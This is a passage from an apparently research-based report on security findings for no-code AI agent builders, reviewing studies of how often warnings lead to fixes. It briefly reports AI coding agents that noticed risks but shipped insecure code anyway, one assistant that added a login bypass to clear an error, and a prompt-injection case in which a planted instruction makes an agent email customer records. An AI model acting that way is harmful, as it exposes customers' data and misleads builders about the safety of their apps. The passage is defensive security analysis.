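A vendor could also withhold the top grade unless the scan has covered a minimum set of risks. This would have prevented the empty skill's "Pass". Lovable's scan could have reported that access rules existed but hadn't been tested. The grading scale proposed in the previous section gives an A when the scan has completed its checks and found nothing. That definition is accurate, but builders will probably think the A describes the agent, so a scan with only three checks shouldn't be able to award one.

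Nobody appears to have tested this with builders either. In the padlock survey, which is only a rough comparison, replacing the padlock with a neutral icon reduced the share of people willing to order by 21 percentage points. The shop was legitimate, so some people would have given up a safe purchase. A builder who gets no grade might likewise abandon a sound agent, or decide that the card is broken.

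However, people had seen padlocks for decades, and some took a missing padlock as a bad sign. Builders don't yet expect an A from a report card, so a vendor with a narrow scan can start with "No problems found in 2 checks" and introduce an A once the scan covers more. That should be easier than taking the A away after builders have learned to trust it.

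## How many people carry out the recommended fixes

A finding protects people only if someone changes the agent in response. The fix rate is the share of reported real problems that people correctly repair. It excludes false alarms, which need no repair, and problems the scan missed. A real problem counts as unrepaired if the builder dismisses it or marks it as resolved without changing anything.

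### How the losses multiply

Suppose 90% of builders receive a finding, 80% of those notice it, 70% of those understand it, 70% of those decide to act and 60% of those make the right repair. Then:

Fix rate = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 21%

The figures are invented, but they suggest that improving repairs would help more than reaching more builders. Getting the finding to every builder would raise the fix rate only to 24%, while getting 90% of attempted repairs right would raise it to 32%.

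The fix rate also excludes faults that the scan doesn't look for. In the earlier example, a scan that looked for three of ten equally common kinds of fault found 27% of all faults. If builders repaired 21% of those, they would remove only about 6% of all faults.

A fix rate is hard to interpret without a control group, because some people fix faults without being warned, for example by installing a routine update or switching off a device they no longer use. The best evidence therefore comes from trials in which researchers warned some owners but not others.

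### Telling website owners about security faults

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks later, many servers were still vulnerable, and a research team emailed the organizations responsible for them, contacting a random half first and the rest nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. Both figures include organizations that had not finished patching.

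All 17 contacts who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, so ignorance doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Their most common explanations were that they didn't control the remaining servers or that their own scans had missed them.

Many site owners did only part of the repair. Patching stopped further leaks, but an attacker might already have copied the secret key behind a site's certificate, so owners also had to replace the certificate and revoke the old one. One analysis found that about 93% of websites had patched correctly within three weeks, but only 13% had taken the other steps. Separate scans found that 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept using the old key. The help-desk builder would make a similar mistake if they turned on sign-in but left the database connection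 on their own account.

Heartbleed was front-page news, and campaigns about less famous faults have had less success. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) found that detailed messages sent directly to the people responsible worked best. Even so, most recipients did nothing, those who acted often made only partial repairs, and repeating the message didn't help.

Another campaign that year covered nearly 36,000 websites, most of them running the publishing software WordPress. After a month, the fault was gone from 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites and 23.3% of those in the control group. Many owners had simply updated WordPress. The notices made a clearer difference for a smaller set of sites with faults in their own code, which no routine update would repair. Of these, 12.6% of the notified sites were fixed, compared with 2.2% of the control group.

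In February 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to find out where such messages get lost (*Didn't You Hear Me?*). They notified the owners of about 20,000 websites and left about 4,000 others as a control group. Some of the sites ran an outdated version of WordPress. The others had a publicly accessible folder from which an attacker could reconstruct the site's source code, including any passwords in it. Six weeks later, owners had closed about 24% of the exposed folders after a notice and 13% without one. For WordPress, the figures were 17% and 14%.

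One group of owners received an email that linked to a detailed report. The email included a picture that loaded from the researchers' server, so the researchers could tell whether anyone had opened the message. Each percentage in the table is a share of the number in the row above it.

| Stage | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites whose owners the researchers emailed | 1,548 | 2,370 |
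| Someone opened the email | 490 (32%) | 642 (27%) |
| Someone then viewed the report | 129 (26%) | 96 (15%) |
| The site then got fixed | 96 (74%) | 32 (33%) |

Technical barriers explain part of the first loss. For about 13% to 15% of sites, none of the addresses the researchers tried worked. Recipients using Google's mail service loaded the picture 10% of the time, compared with 37% for most other providers, probably because Google's spam filter caught many of the messages. Signing the emails cryptographically didn't solve the problem, and no version of the message did significantly better than all the others. Telephone calls, letters and social media didn't look more promising either.

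Owners closed 24% of the exposed folders, compared with the 6% expected if these stages were the only route to a repair. Some would have closed them without a warning, as some owners in the control group did. Others seem to have learned enough from the email itself, because 24% of the owners who opened it but never viewed the report still fixed the fault. Multiplying the stages can therefore underestimate the fix rate when people can skip one. A report card could help people who skip the details by putting the problem and its repair in the first line of each finding.

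Some people have sensible reasons for leaving a fault alone. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 WordPress owners who had viewed a report without acting on it. Only 15 replied, and six of them thought the repair unnecessary, for example because they were about to stop using WordPress. Others worried that an update would break their plugins. A fix rate of 100% is therefore the wrong target, and a builder who plans to delete an agent tomorrow can reasonably ignore most findings.

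Who sends a message and how the problem is described can greatly affect how many people fix it. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, checked 1.3 million websites for a data-protection fault and found it on 12.7%. They then ran a randomized trial with several thousand of the owners, varying the sender, the medium and the description of the fault. Overall, 56.6% of notified owners fixed it, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The rate was 76.3% for letters from a legal research group that described the fault as a breach of the law, and 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that described it as a privacy issue.

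Those two messages differed in three ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the legal wording alone. The repair was a small change to one setting, which probably helps explain why even the weakest message did better than most earlier campaigns. The small repair also makes the trial a closer match for the help-desk agent than Heartbleed is. If an exposed customer table breaks data-protection law, there is good reason to mention that on the card, but the claim has to be true for that agent.

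### Cutting off the connection

An email is easy to ignore. Some internet providers instead quarantine customers with an infected device, redirecting their web browsing to a page that explains the problem and how to fix it. At the provider in the studies below, customers can still reach a few dozen approved sites, such as online banking. They can release themselves by filling in a form about what they did, which nobody checks, but they lose this option after two quarantines within a month.

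*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of quarantine with 123 of the provider's customers. Each had a device, such as a camera, infected with Mirai, malware that uses household gadgets to attack other people's systems. One group went into quarantine, another received only an email, and a control group heard nothing for two weeks.

The same team studied a different problem in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which covered 1,688 customers whose devices answered requests from anyone on the internet. Attackers can exploit such devices to flood a third party with traffic. The provider sent notices about them only one day a week and had limited space in quarantine, so chance largely decided which treatment each customer got.

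| Treatment | Infected devices clean after two weeks | Exposed devices fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 92% | 87% |
| Email only | 77% | 75% |
| No notice | 74% | 53% |

Quarantine did best in both studies. The figures in the bottom row are high partly because switching a device off removes Mirai, so many owners cleaned theirs by accident. In the second study, nearly 30% of the devices in the group without notices also showed up in only one daily scan. Some had probably just moved to another network, but they still counted as fixed. Leaving out all the devices seen only once would reduce the 53% to roughly a third and make both kinds of notice look considerably more effective.

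Email made no detectable difference to infected devices in the first study but apparently made a large difference to exposed devices in the second. The first study had only about 40 people in each group, and three-quarters of the infections went away even without a notice, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect and doesn't show that email is useless.

Quarantine seems to work partly because people can't overlook it. Of the customers whom the provider quarantined once for an exposed device, two-thirds released themselves with a form that would have let them out whether or not they had fixed the problem. Of those, 86% had fixed it, compared with 90% of those who got help from staff. This is encouraging for publish gates that a builder can override, though the builder would have to lose something as noticeable as an internet connection. Results were weaker for ordinary computer malware.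 Çetin and colleagues report that 69% of the 1,208 customers in an earlier study, *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), cleaned up after their first quarantine.

Better instructions had little visible effect in the Mirai study. The researchers replaced the provider's technical page with numbered steps in plainer language. The share of clean devices was 88% with the old page and 92% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Many customers also misunderstood the problem, and some ran antivirus software on their computer to clean an infected camera. They may have succeeded anyway because they also restarted the camera. Restarting an agent doesn't change who can open it, so a no-code builder can't fix that problem by accident in the same way.

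In *The Thing Doesn’t Have a Name*, Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) telephoned 17 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai and listened as they worked through five recommended steps: identify the infected device, change its password, restart it, reset the router to its factory settings and change the router's password. Only four customers completed every step that applied to them.

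People were motivated to carry out the fixes. One person moved boxes to reach a device, and nobody gave up before the end. But only three changed the suspected device's password. Others couldn't find out how, or thought the device didn't have a password. A customer who consulted the manual found "only... things that prevent us from suing them". Nine people restarted the router instead of resetting it, in some cases because the provider's help page described restarting first. Nobody could tell whether the malware had gone.

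Fourteen of the 17 devices disappeared from the infection data over the next four days, but three of those came back within two weeks. A scan straight after the repair would have counted those three as fixed. The participants also had a researcher on the telephone, which probably made them try harder than they would have alone. A builder has some advantages, because the card can identify the exact connector and the scan can check the new setting. But "run the connection on each user's own account", like "change the password of the device", describes an outcome without giving the steps, and a builder who doesn't know which menu to open may get no further than those customers did.

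### Advice inside programming tools

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested giving programmers security advice while they write code. The study had 53 programmers encrypt data in Python. For some of them, the encryption library printed a warning whenever they chose an insecure method, along with advice on a secure alternative. Of those who received the advice, 73% fixed their insecure code, and the advice significantly improved security compared with the ordinary library.

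That rate is much higher than in most of the website campaigns. The message reached the right person while they had the code open, and it included the repair. The experiment was also short, and participants had nothing else to finish.

Facebook's experience suggests that timing matters in ordinary work too. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, a tool that finds bugs without running the program. At first, the Infer team ran it on the whole codebase overnight and assigned the bugs to programmers. The fix rate was close to zero, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on each change while colleagues were reviewing it, and the fix rate rose above 70%.

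The analysis was the same, and Distefano and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. A programmer who gets a bug report weeks later has to drop their current work and remember how the old code works, and it can be hard to work out who should get the report. Facebook didn't run a randomized trial, and bugs in old code may also be less urgent because the program has been running with them for months. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole jump from almost nothing to 70%.

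Google had a similar problem with a bug-finding tool called FindBugs. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), hundreds of engineers spent a week in May 2009 going through its warnings. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, they filed bug reports for 44%, but only 16% were fixed. Most of the problems they thought worth reporting stayed in the code, even though they had set aside time to deal with them.

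Google later surveyed programmers about some of its other checks. They considered 74% of the issues real problems when a check stopped their code from compiling, but 21% when they received a correction for the same kind of issue in code they had already submitted. People may be more willing to believe a warning about unfinished work, or they may discount problems in old code because nothing has gone wrong yet. In either case, people are less likely to believe late findings as well as less likely to act on them.

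Warning a builder in the minute after they connect the customer table, or at the check before publishing later that day, is like warning an engineer during code review. A dashboard that reports the problem three weeks later is like Facebook's overnight list. Some problems only appear after publication, so warnings about them have to come late. Facebook's figures suggest that few of these problems will be fixed unless the warning goes to a specific person and gives a specific repair.

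The 70% figures come from professionals, though, who could understand the warning and knew how to change the code. At Facebook, a colleague was also reviewing the same change. A builder might be just as willing to fix a problem and still fail to carry out the fix.

### Changing a breached password

Warnings about stolen passwords reach people with no technical training, and they often fail to produce a high fix rate even though nearly everyone has changed a password before. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Only 4 in 10 Internet Users Changed Passwords After Heartbleed, Poll Finds*, reports that only four in ten internet users had changed their passwords when polled after Heartbleed. Heartbleed was an awkward case because people had to work out for themselves which of their accounts it affected, and changing a password achieved little if the site hadn't yet patched its server.

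Google's Password Checkup, a browser extension, checked each login against a database of stolen passwords and warned people about the particular account. In *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (2019), Thomas, Pullman and colleagues analysed its use by nearly 670,000 people. About 1.5% of logins involved a stolen password, and 26% of the warnings led to a new password.

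These people had chosen to install a tool that checks passwords, so they probably cared more about the problem than most. They also received a correct warning about a named account while they were using it. If three-quarters of such warnings don't lead to a repair, a vendor shouldn't assume that a clear and timely finding is enough. Some of the people may have been right not to act, since an old forum account with nothing in it is hardly worth protecting.

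In *Encouraging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024), Zou, Le and colleagues told 1,386 people about a real breach of one of their passwords. Some also read about what could happen if they did nothing, some got instructions for changing the password, some got both, and a control group got neither. Reading about the possible consequences made people more likely to say they would change the password, but only the group that got both was more likely than the control group to change it.

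Both effects were small, but the pattern is a good reason to write findings that state the consequence as well as the fix, like the rewritten one for the help-desk agent. It is also a reason to distrust surveys that ask builders whether they intend to fix something, since a frightening description can make more of them say yes without getting anything fixed.

### When ignoring the advice makes sense

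Herley (2009), in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time and effort on it, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. An unrepaired problem may therefore not be a failure of the message or of the person.

Herley complains that security experts treat users' time as if it were free. He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. The average user loses six minutes a year to this attack, or about one second a day. Any advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more of users' time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

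This is a strong argument against daily chores, such as checking every website's address, but a weaker one against a one-time fix. Turning on sign-in might take the help-desk builder a few minutes and protect the agent for as long as the setting stays on. An average can also obscure what people care about, because many would gladly give up a few minutes a year to avoid a small chance of disaster.

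The bigger difference is that most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a stranger finds the help-desk agent, and that the builder would then spend five hours dealing with the consequences. The builder's expected loss is six minutes a year. If both repairs take ten minutes in total, the builder is better off ignoring the finding, at least for the first year. But if the table holds 2,000 customers, and each would spend an hour changing passwords and checking accounts, their combined expected loss is 40 hours, or 240 times as long as the repairs take. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic for any agent with access to many people's data.

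Herley's reasoning therefore helps predict what builders will do, but it doesn't justify ignoring a finding when the harm falls on others. Builders may still care about that harm. The exposed devices in *Tell Me You Fixed It* mainly endangered strangers, yet three-quarters of the customers who got only an email fixed theirs. One of Bouwmeester's participants asked why Mirai mattered when everything at home was working. After the researcher explained that criminals used infected devices against other people, the participant was "happy to cooperate".

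However, goodwill doesn't always lead people to make a repair. In the study of exposed devices, 16% of notified customers wouldn't make the repair because they didn't want to change how they used the device, and about 11% complained about the disruption of quarantine. A building tool can encourage builders to fix a problem by making the repair quicker, or by making it inconvenient to leave the problem alone, as quarantine does and blocking publication would. It can also show builders who would be harmed, but even a well-written sentence about their customers probably won't be enough if the repair still takes an hour and breaks the agent.

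Herley's argument also gives vendors a reason to be careful about minor findings. If 1,000 builders each spend ten minutes removing an unused connection flagged by a card, they spend about 167 hours in total. That may be worthwhile if the connection still reaches sensitive data, but a vendor that never weighs the time against the likely harm will keep adding findings that take more work to fix than the problem justifies.

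### What agent developers fix first

Professional agent developers make similar trade-offs. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. The developers ranked five risks they considered relevant to their own agent and explained the order.

Their reasons mostly concerned whether the product would succeed. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after release and 11 legal compliance. They gave less attention to harms further from the product, such as lost jobs or weaker privacy for the public. One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

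Twenty-two developers said the engineering work that safeguards require held them back, and 12 mentioned the effect on performance. One said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Fifteen said some risks belonged to another team or lay outside their job. One team depended on a tool with a known vulnerability that the tool's owners didn't consider a priority, so the team had to work around it.

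Some of the developers ranked a risk higher because nobody yet understood how to deal with it, and lower when the solution looked straightforward. That may make sense for a team that will get to the easy repairs later, but it could backfire on a report card, because postponing a one-minute fix leaves the customer table as exposed as postponing a difficult one.

These interviews record what people said about their priorities, not what they fixed. Lee and colleagues also recruited only developers who had already worked on the risks of agents, at a company with an AI ethics board. Other developers may well pay less attention to risk. No-code builders probably also prioritize a working product, since the vibe coders in Fawzy and colleagues' survey mainly wanted their code to work.

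A finding is more persuasive to such a builder if it connects the fault to something they already want. The help-desk builder wants colleagues to rely on the agent, so a card can warn, without exaggerating, that the security team may shut the agent down if a stranger finds the customer table first.

### Owning an agent without the skill to repair it

Unlike the warnings in these studies, a card inside the building tool doesn't depend on a guessed email address or have to get past a spam filter. It can also reach builders while they are working on the agent, and they have little reason to suspect fraud. The overall results of the website campaigns therefore probably underestimate what a card could achieve.

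The more useful comparison is with owners who had viewed a report. About three-quarters of those with exposed source code fixed it, compared with a third of those with outdated WordPress. Stock and colleagues suggest that skill explains some of the difference, because the exposed folders came from a programmers' tool, while people with no technical background can install WordPress. Neglect probably also contributes. The WordPress sites that got fixed had last published something 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for the others. A builder at the publish gate may have as little training as a WordPress owner but is not neglecting the agent, so a third seems a cautious guess at how many would make repairs of similar difficulty. An owner who hasn't opened the agent for months is more like the owner of a neglected site.

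The builder usually controls the agent's settings, which avoids many of the disputes between teams that the IBM developers described. But the builder doesn't necessarily control every system the agent connects to. When the help-desk builder sets the database connection to use each person's own account, colleagues without permission to see the customer table will get an error. Some of them shouldn't have access, so their errors show that the repair worked. Others may need access for their jobs, and only the database's administrator can grant it. A builder who doesn't expect these errors may think the repair broke the agent and undo it.

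A finding could prevent that by including whom to ask and what will change, such as "After this change, colleagues will need their own access to the customer database." Letting the builder forward the finding to an administrator, with the agent's details attached, would also help when the repair needs rights the builder doesn't have. Forwarding the finding doesn't fix the problem, so the card should keep the finding open until a scan confirms the new setting.

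A vendor that wants to know its fix rate should scan again both straight away and some weeks later, to catch builders who undo a repair. It should also count deleted agents separately. Deleting an exposed agent removes the danger, but if most builders respond to a finding by giving up on the agent, the card has a different problem from one that builders ignore.

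## Fixes that the tool prepares, applies or sets by default

A builder may understand a finding and want to fix the agent but be unable to find the right menu. The building tool has just read the faulty setting, so it could help fix it. It could give the builder instructions, prepare a change for them to accept, or make the change automatically. It could also start every agent with safe settings, so there is less to fix.

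| Help | What the builder must understand | What can break | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The problem and every step of the repair | The builder changes the wrong setting or stops halfway | The builder has to remember the old settings |
| Prepared change | What the change will do and whom it affects | People or features that the tool didn't know about lose access | The tool restores the settings it replaced |
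| Automatic repair | Nothing beforehand, but enough afterwards to recognize a side effect | The same, and the builder may not know that anything changed | The builder finds the change in a log, then reverses it |
| Safe default | Nothing, unless the agent needs an exception | A legitimate use doesn't work until the builder changes the setting | The builder changes the setting and loses the protection |

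When the tool does more of the work, the builder has to understand less in advance, but a false alarm can do more damage. Suppose the tool wrongly flags a shop's public question-and-answer agent for not requiring sign-in. The owner can ignore an instruction to turn on sign-in, but an automatic repair would lock out the shop's customers.

Nobody appears to have compared how well these kinds of help work for people who build agents without code. The best evidence on fixes that the tool prepares comes from studies of programmers.

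### What programmers do with prepared updates

Most software uses packages of code that other people maintain, and old versions often contain known security flaws. Dependabot, a bot on the code-hosting site GitHub, finds outdated packages in a project and prepares an edit to update them. The project's developers can read the edit and merge it with a click, much as a builder would accept a prepared fix on a report card.

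Developers accept most of these updates. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found that developers in 1,823 projects merged 70% of about 503,000 routine updates and roughly 75% of 37,000 that removed a known vulnerability. Both rates are well above those of most campaigns that only told website owners about a fault. Developers merged half of the accepted routine updates within about four hours. But the study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot updates, so it left out projects that had ignored the bot.

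Other studies found slightly lower rates. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates and 3% broke the build. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that developers in the community around Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, merged 69% of Dependabot's proposals and 89% of those written by people.

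An unmerged update doesn't always mean that the fault went unrepaired. When He and colleagues looked at ten unmerged proposals that developers had responded to, Dependabot had closed nine because a newer version had come out or the developers had updated the package by hand. A report card that counted only accepted fixes could similarly miss builders who changed the setting themselves.

Developers were slower to merge security updates than routine ones, although most of those surveyed said they prioritized security updates. In projects that weren't using Dependabot for routine updates at the time, the median wait for a security update was about 18 hours. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a similar delay with changes proposed by AI coding agents. The median review took 3.9 hours for security changes and about seven minutes for others, a delay the study attributes partly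 to closer review. But Rabbi (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related changes from AI agents and found that developers merged many flawed ones and often rejected others because nobody followed up or because tests were missing. Since programmers approve flawed changes, a builder's click on "Accept" is weak evidence that a fix is right.

Prepared changes can also overwhelm people. Half of the projects in the Dependabot study had received more than 200 proposals. Of the 131 developers who answered the survey, 31% agreed that the bot often opened more than they could handle, while 47% disagreed. About 11% of the projects had dropped Dependabot for an alternative. An older bot, Greenkeeper, had done worse. Projects that used it merged only 32% of its proposals, although they updated their packages 1.6 times as often. Developers were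 tired of the notifications and became suspicious of updates after one broke their code.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes delaying updates and delivering them in batches as a way to give developers fewer proposals to sort through. Delaying the repair of an exposed customer table would be a bad idea, but batching would work well because the help-desk builder could accept both repairs at once.

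Many software projects also run automatic tests on every proposed update, and some developers merge whatever passes without looking at it. Most no-code builders lack such tests and usually have only a few questions they typed in to check whether the agent worked. The building tool could save those questions and rerun them after a repair, which would at least show the builder whether the agent still does its job.

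### Lovable's scan and automatic repairs

Lovable goes further than preparing a change. On June 1, 2026, Lovable (2026) announced a system that scans an app whenever its builder publishes it. The scan runs in the background for 10 to 15 seconds and checks the project's configuration, its database structure and the rules about who can read which records. It also looks for sensitive data exposed on the internet.

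The scan has three possible outcomes: a pass, warnings or critical issues. Critical issues block publication only if an administrator has chosen that setting.

Builders can also opt in to automatic repair. Lovable's coding agent then fixes simple, low-risk findings, making only changes that shouldn't affect how the app works. The announcement is unclear about the timing, placing the repairs both during the scan and later, while the builder continues working on the app. If the repairs happen later, an app could go live with a fault that the tool can fix.

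Lovable's deeper scan takes two to four minutes and uses AI to review the app's code for logic flaws, which the quick scan doesn't check. Lovable recommends the deeper scan before a public launch, after major changes to an app's structure, or when the app handles sensitive data. It never requires this scan, so a builder can publish an app full of customer records after only the quick one.

Limiting automatic repair to harmless changes is sensible, but it excludes many of the most important repairs. Any repair to the help-desk agent's sign-in will cut somebody off, because it is meant to cut off strangers. A person needs to decide how to handle serious findings like that one, so automatic repair works best for small problems that would otherwise distract the builder from them. The announcement doesn't explain how to reverse a repair, which a builder would need to know if a supposedly harmless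 change caused problems.

Lovable also keeps a "security memory", a record of the findings a builder dismisses or accepts and of anything the builder explains about the app. The scanner and the coding agent both use this record later, and builders can edit it directly. The company says the memory reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its own testing, but it doesn't explain how it ran the test.

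The number of ignored findings can fall without builders repairing more faults. Suppose a scan reports 100 findings, and builders repair 50 and ignore 50. If the memory then hides ten findings that builders have already dismissed, the number ignored falls by 20%, to 40. Builders still repair 50, so the share of displayed findings that they repair rises from 50% to 56%, although no app is any safer.

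Hiding those ten findings is useful if they were all false alarms, since builders will pay more attention to the rest, but dangerous if one of them was real. The help-desk builder might record in a memory like this that the agent is only for internal use, which is the mistaken belief that the sign-in warning should correct. The scanner could then stop reporting the problem. To find out whether the memory makes apps safer, Lovable would have to count the real faults that disappear from published apps, and it hasn't released that figure.

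### Whether AI can make the repair

Changing a setting is easy to automate because the correct value is known. Rewriting an agent's instructions or the code behind an app is harder, and a tool would probably use a language model to do it.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that by November 2026 publicly available AI systems could repair real software without human help, and that most of their repairs were right, though each was still worth checking. Systems available only to selected partners had reached expert level. Their main example is a programme that OpenAI uses on its own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that AI agents wrote all the repairs and tested them on running services to check that each one removed the flaw and broke nothing else. The company later reversed only 0.53% of the repairs.

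That figure counts only the repairs that OpenAI withdrew, so it could miss one that left a security hole open without anyone noticing. OpenAI also found that some repairs its engineers had merged hadn't reached all of its running systems. Unlike a no-code builder, the company had more than 250 people working on the project and realistic copies of its services for testing.

AI is worse at repairing flaws that involve a language model, which are the kind an agent is likely to have. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of repair tool and model on up to 41 such flaws. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8%, and the best one repaired 22 of the 41. Seven of the flaws involved a model choosing a tool or deciding what to send to it, as when a planted instruction makes the help-desk agent email customer records.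 No combination repaired more than two of those seven.

Many of the failed repairs would have looked fine to a builder. Depending on the repair tool, 27% to 44% of the failures kept the software working but left it open to attack. Another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke something useful. In one case, the AI tried to stop a dangerous database command by rejecting queries that contained certain words, which also blocked harmless queries with words like "attach". The set of flaws is small. Some of the models were also old, so current ones would probably do better. But the two kinds of failure are a good reason to test every repair with both an attack and an ordinary request.

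An AI tool can also notice a risk without fixing it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes an experiment with 70 flaws from real AI-built apps. The researchers restored each app to its state before the flaw appeared, then had a coding agent rebuild the same feature three times under each of eight conditions. The flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those (21%), the agent explicitly recognized the risk but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix.

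The researchers looked for this only in runs where the flaw came back, so the result doesn't show how often agents recognize a risk and deal with it properly. But it shows that "the AI has reviewed this" is a poor reason to close a finding. A comment in the code doesn't help a builder who never opens the code. Asking the agent to review its own changes reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 25.7% to 23.8%. Telling it that the code should be ready for production reduced the share to 11.0%.

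Instructions about security can also create new problems. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents each build 100 web applications from a plain description, and the same 100 again with an added paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners then checked all 400 applications.

| | Plain description | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
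| Average findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Serious findings in outside packages | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph cut the number of findings by about a third, but it also led the agents to use about twice as many outside packages, some with known flaws. The agents also added sign-in features to applications that had no user accounts. Andročec didn't confirm that attackers could exploit any of the findings, and the experiment tested instructions given before building, not repairs made afterwards. Still, a tool that rescans only for the original problem after an AI repair could miss a new one that the repair introduced.

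*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) leaves for future research whether non-experts can trust a model to fix its own faulty code. For now, a report card should use predefined, tested changes for settings and keep AI-written repairs for problems that changing a setting can't solve.

### Defaults, good and bad

A safe default protects people who never read a warning. In 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification for its users, so that signing in requires both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone. In *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, Google set a target of enrolling 150 million more people by the end of that year. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, February 2022) reported that Google had passed the target and that compromised accounts among those users had fallen by 50%.

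It isn't clear what Google compared. SC Magazine took the figure to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as others, but Kim's wording could also describe a fall over time. Google didn't report a randomized trial, so other differences between the accounts, or other changes in the same period, may explain part of the result. A large effect is still plausible, since a stolen password is much less useful if the thief also needs the owner's phone. By contrast, only about a quarter of Google's warnings about stolen passwords led people to change their passwords.

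Defaults can also speed up repairs. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which silent updates took 27 days to fix half of the machines, compared with 41 days for updates that people installed themselves.

Defaults can also cause harm when they are unsafe. In 2026, the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Red Access said some of the tools made apps public unless the builder changed the setting. Axios confirmed several of the exposures, including complete customer-service conversations from a British cabinet supplier.

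Replit's chief executive objected that people should expect public apps to be accessible and that builders can change the setting with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. The companies have a point about the larger number, because only about 1.3% of the items were found to contain sensitive data and many of the others were probably meant to be public. Red Access's figures also don't show how many of the 5,000 were public because of a default.

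But the one-click argument better supports making apps private by default. A builder who forgets to make an app public will soon hear complaints from visitors who can't open it, but will see nothing wrong if an app meant to be private is left public.

Copilot Studio already has safe defaults for sign-in, credentials and sharing, and the help-desk builder overrode one of them. Defaults can't prevent overrides, and AI tools can make them easier. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that current platforms tend to carry out a builder's prompt without checking it against separate security requirements. A builder who types "make this work without a login" may therefore get an agent that requires no sign-in.

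An AI assistant can weaken a protection even when the request doesn't mention security. The audit of AI-built apps traced 100 of its 1,186 vulnerabilities to attempts to fix a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, the AI responded to a login error by adding a way to bypass the login. A builder who turns on sign-in, sees errors and asks an AI assistant to remove them could easily undo the repair.

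### Repairing the help-desk agent

The help-desk agent needs both sign-in and a database connection that runs on each user's own credentials. A tool could prepare the two changes together. The prepared fix described below is a suggestion, not an existing feature of Copilot Studio.

Before the builder accepts the fix, the tool should show who will lose access. The agent's past conversations may be little help, because visitors never had to identify themselves. The tool could instead take the list of people who are supposed to use the agent, such as the support team, and check which of them have permission to read the customer table. With invented numbers, the card might then show:

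> People outside the company will no longer be able to use this agent. Nine of the 12 people on the support team can keep looking up customers. The other three will need access from the database administrator.

If the builder isn't allowed to see colleagues' database permissions, the tool can send this preview to the administrator, who has to grant the missing access anyway.

The preview should list any scheduled jobs and other programs that use the agent, as well as the people, because the change can break those too. If the agent also answers tickets automatically at night, no colleague is signed in, so the database connection has no user account to run on. That job would need its own account, limited to the record of the customer who filed the ticket. Other software may rely on the agent as well. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that changed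 how one part of a system handled sign-in, after which other parts that depended on it stopped working.

The builder can then try the fix on a draft. The tool requests the same invented customer's record three times: as a colleague with permission, as a colleague without it, and as a visitor who hasn't signed in. Only the colleague with permission should get the record. The tool should also repeat the builder's ordinary test questions to check whether the fix has broken something else.

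A repaired draft doesn't protect anyone until the builder publishes it, so the rescan has to check the published agent before closing the sign-in and credentials findings. The risk of prompt injection remains after these fixes.

The builder may want to wait until the three colleagues have access, which could take a week. In the meantime, the card could offer to disconnect the customer table, so that strangers couldn't reach the data but the agent could still answer general questions.

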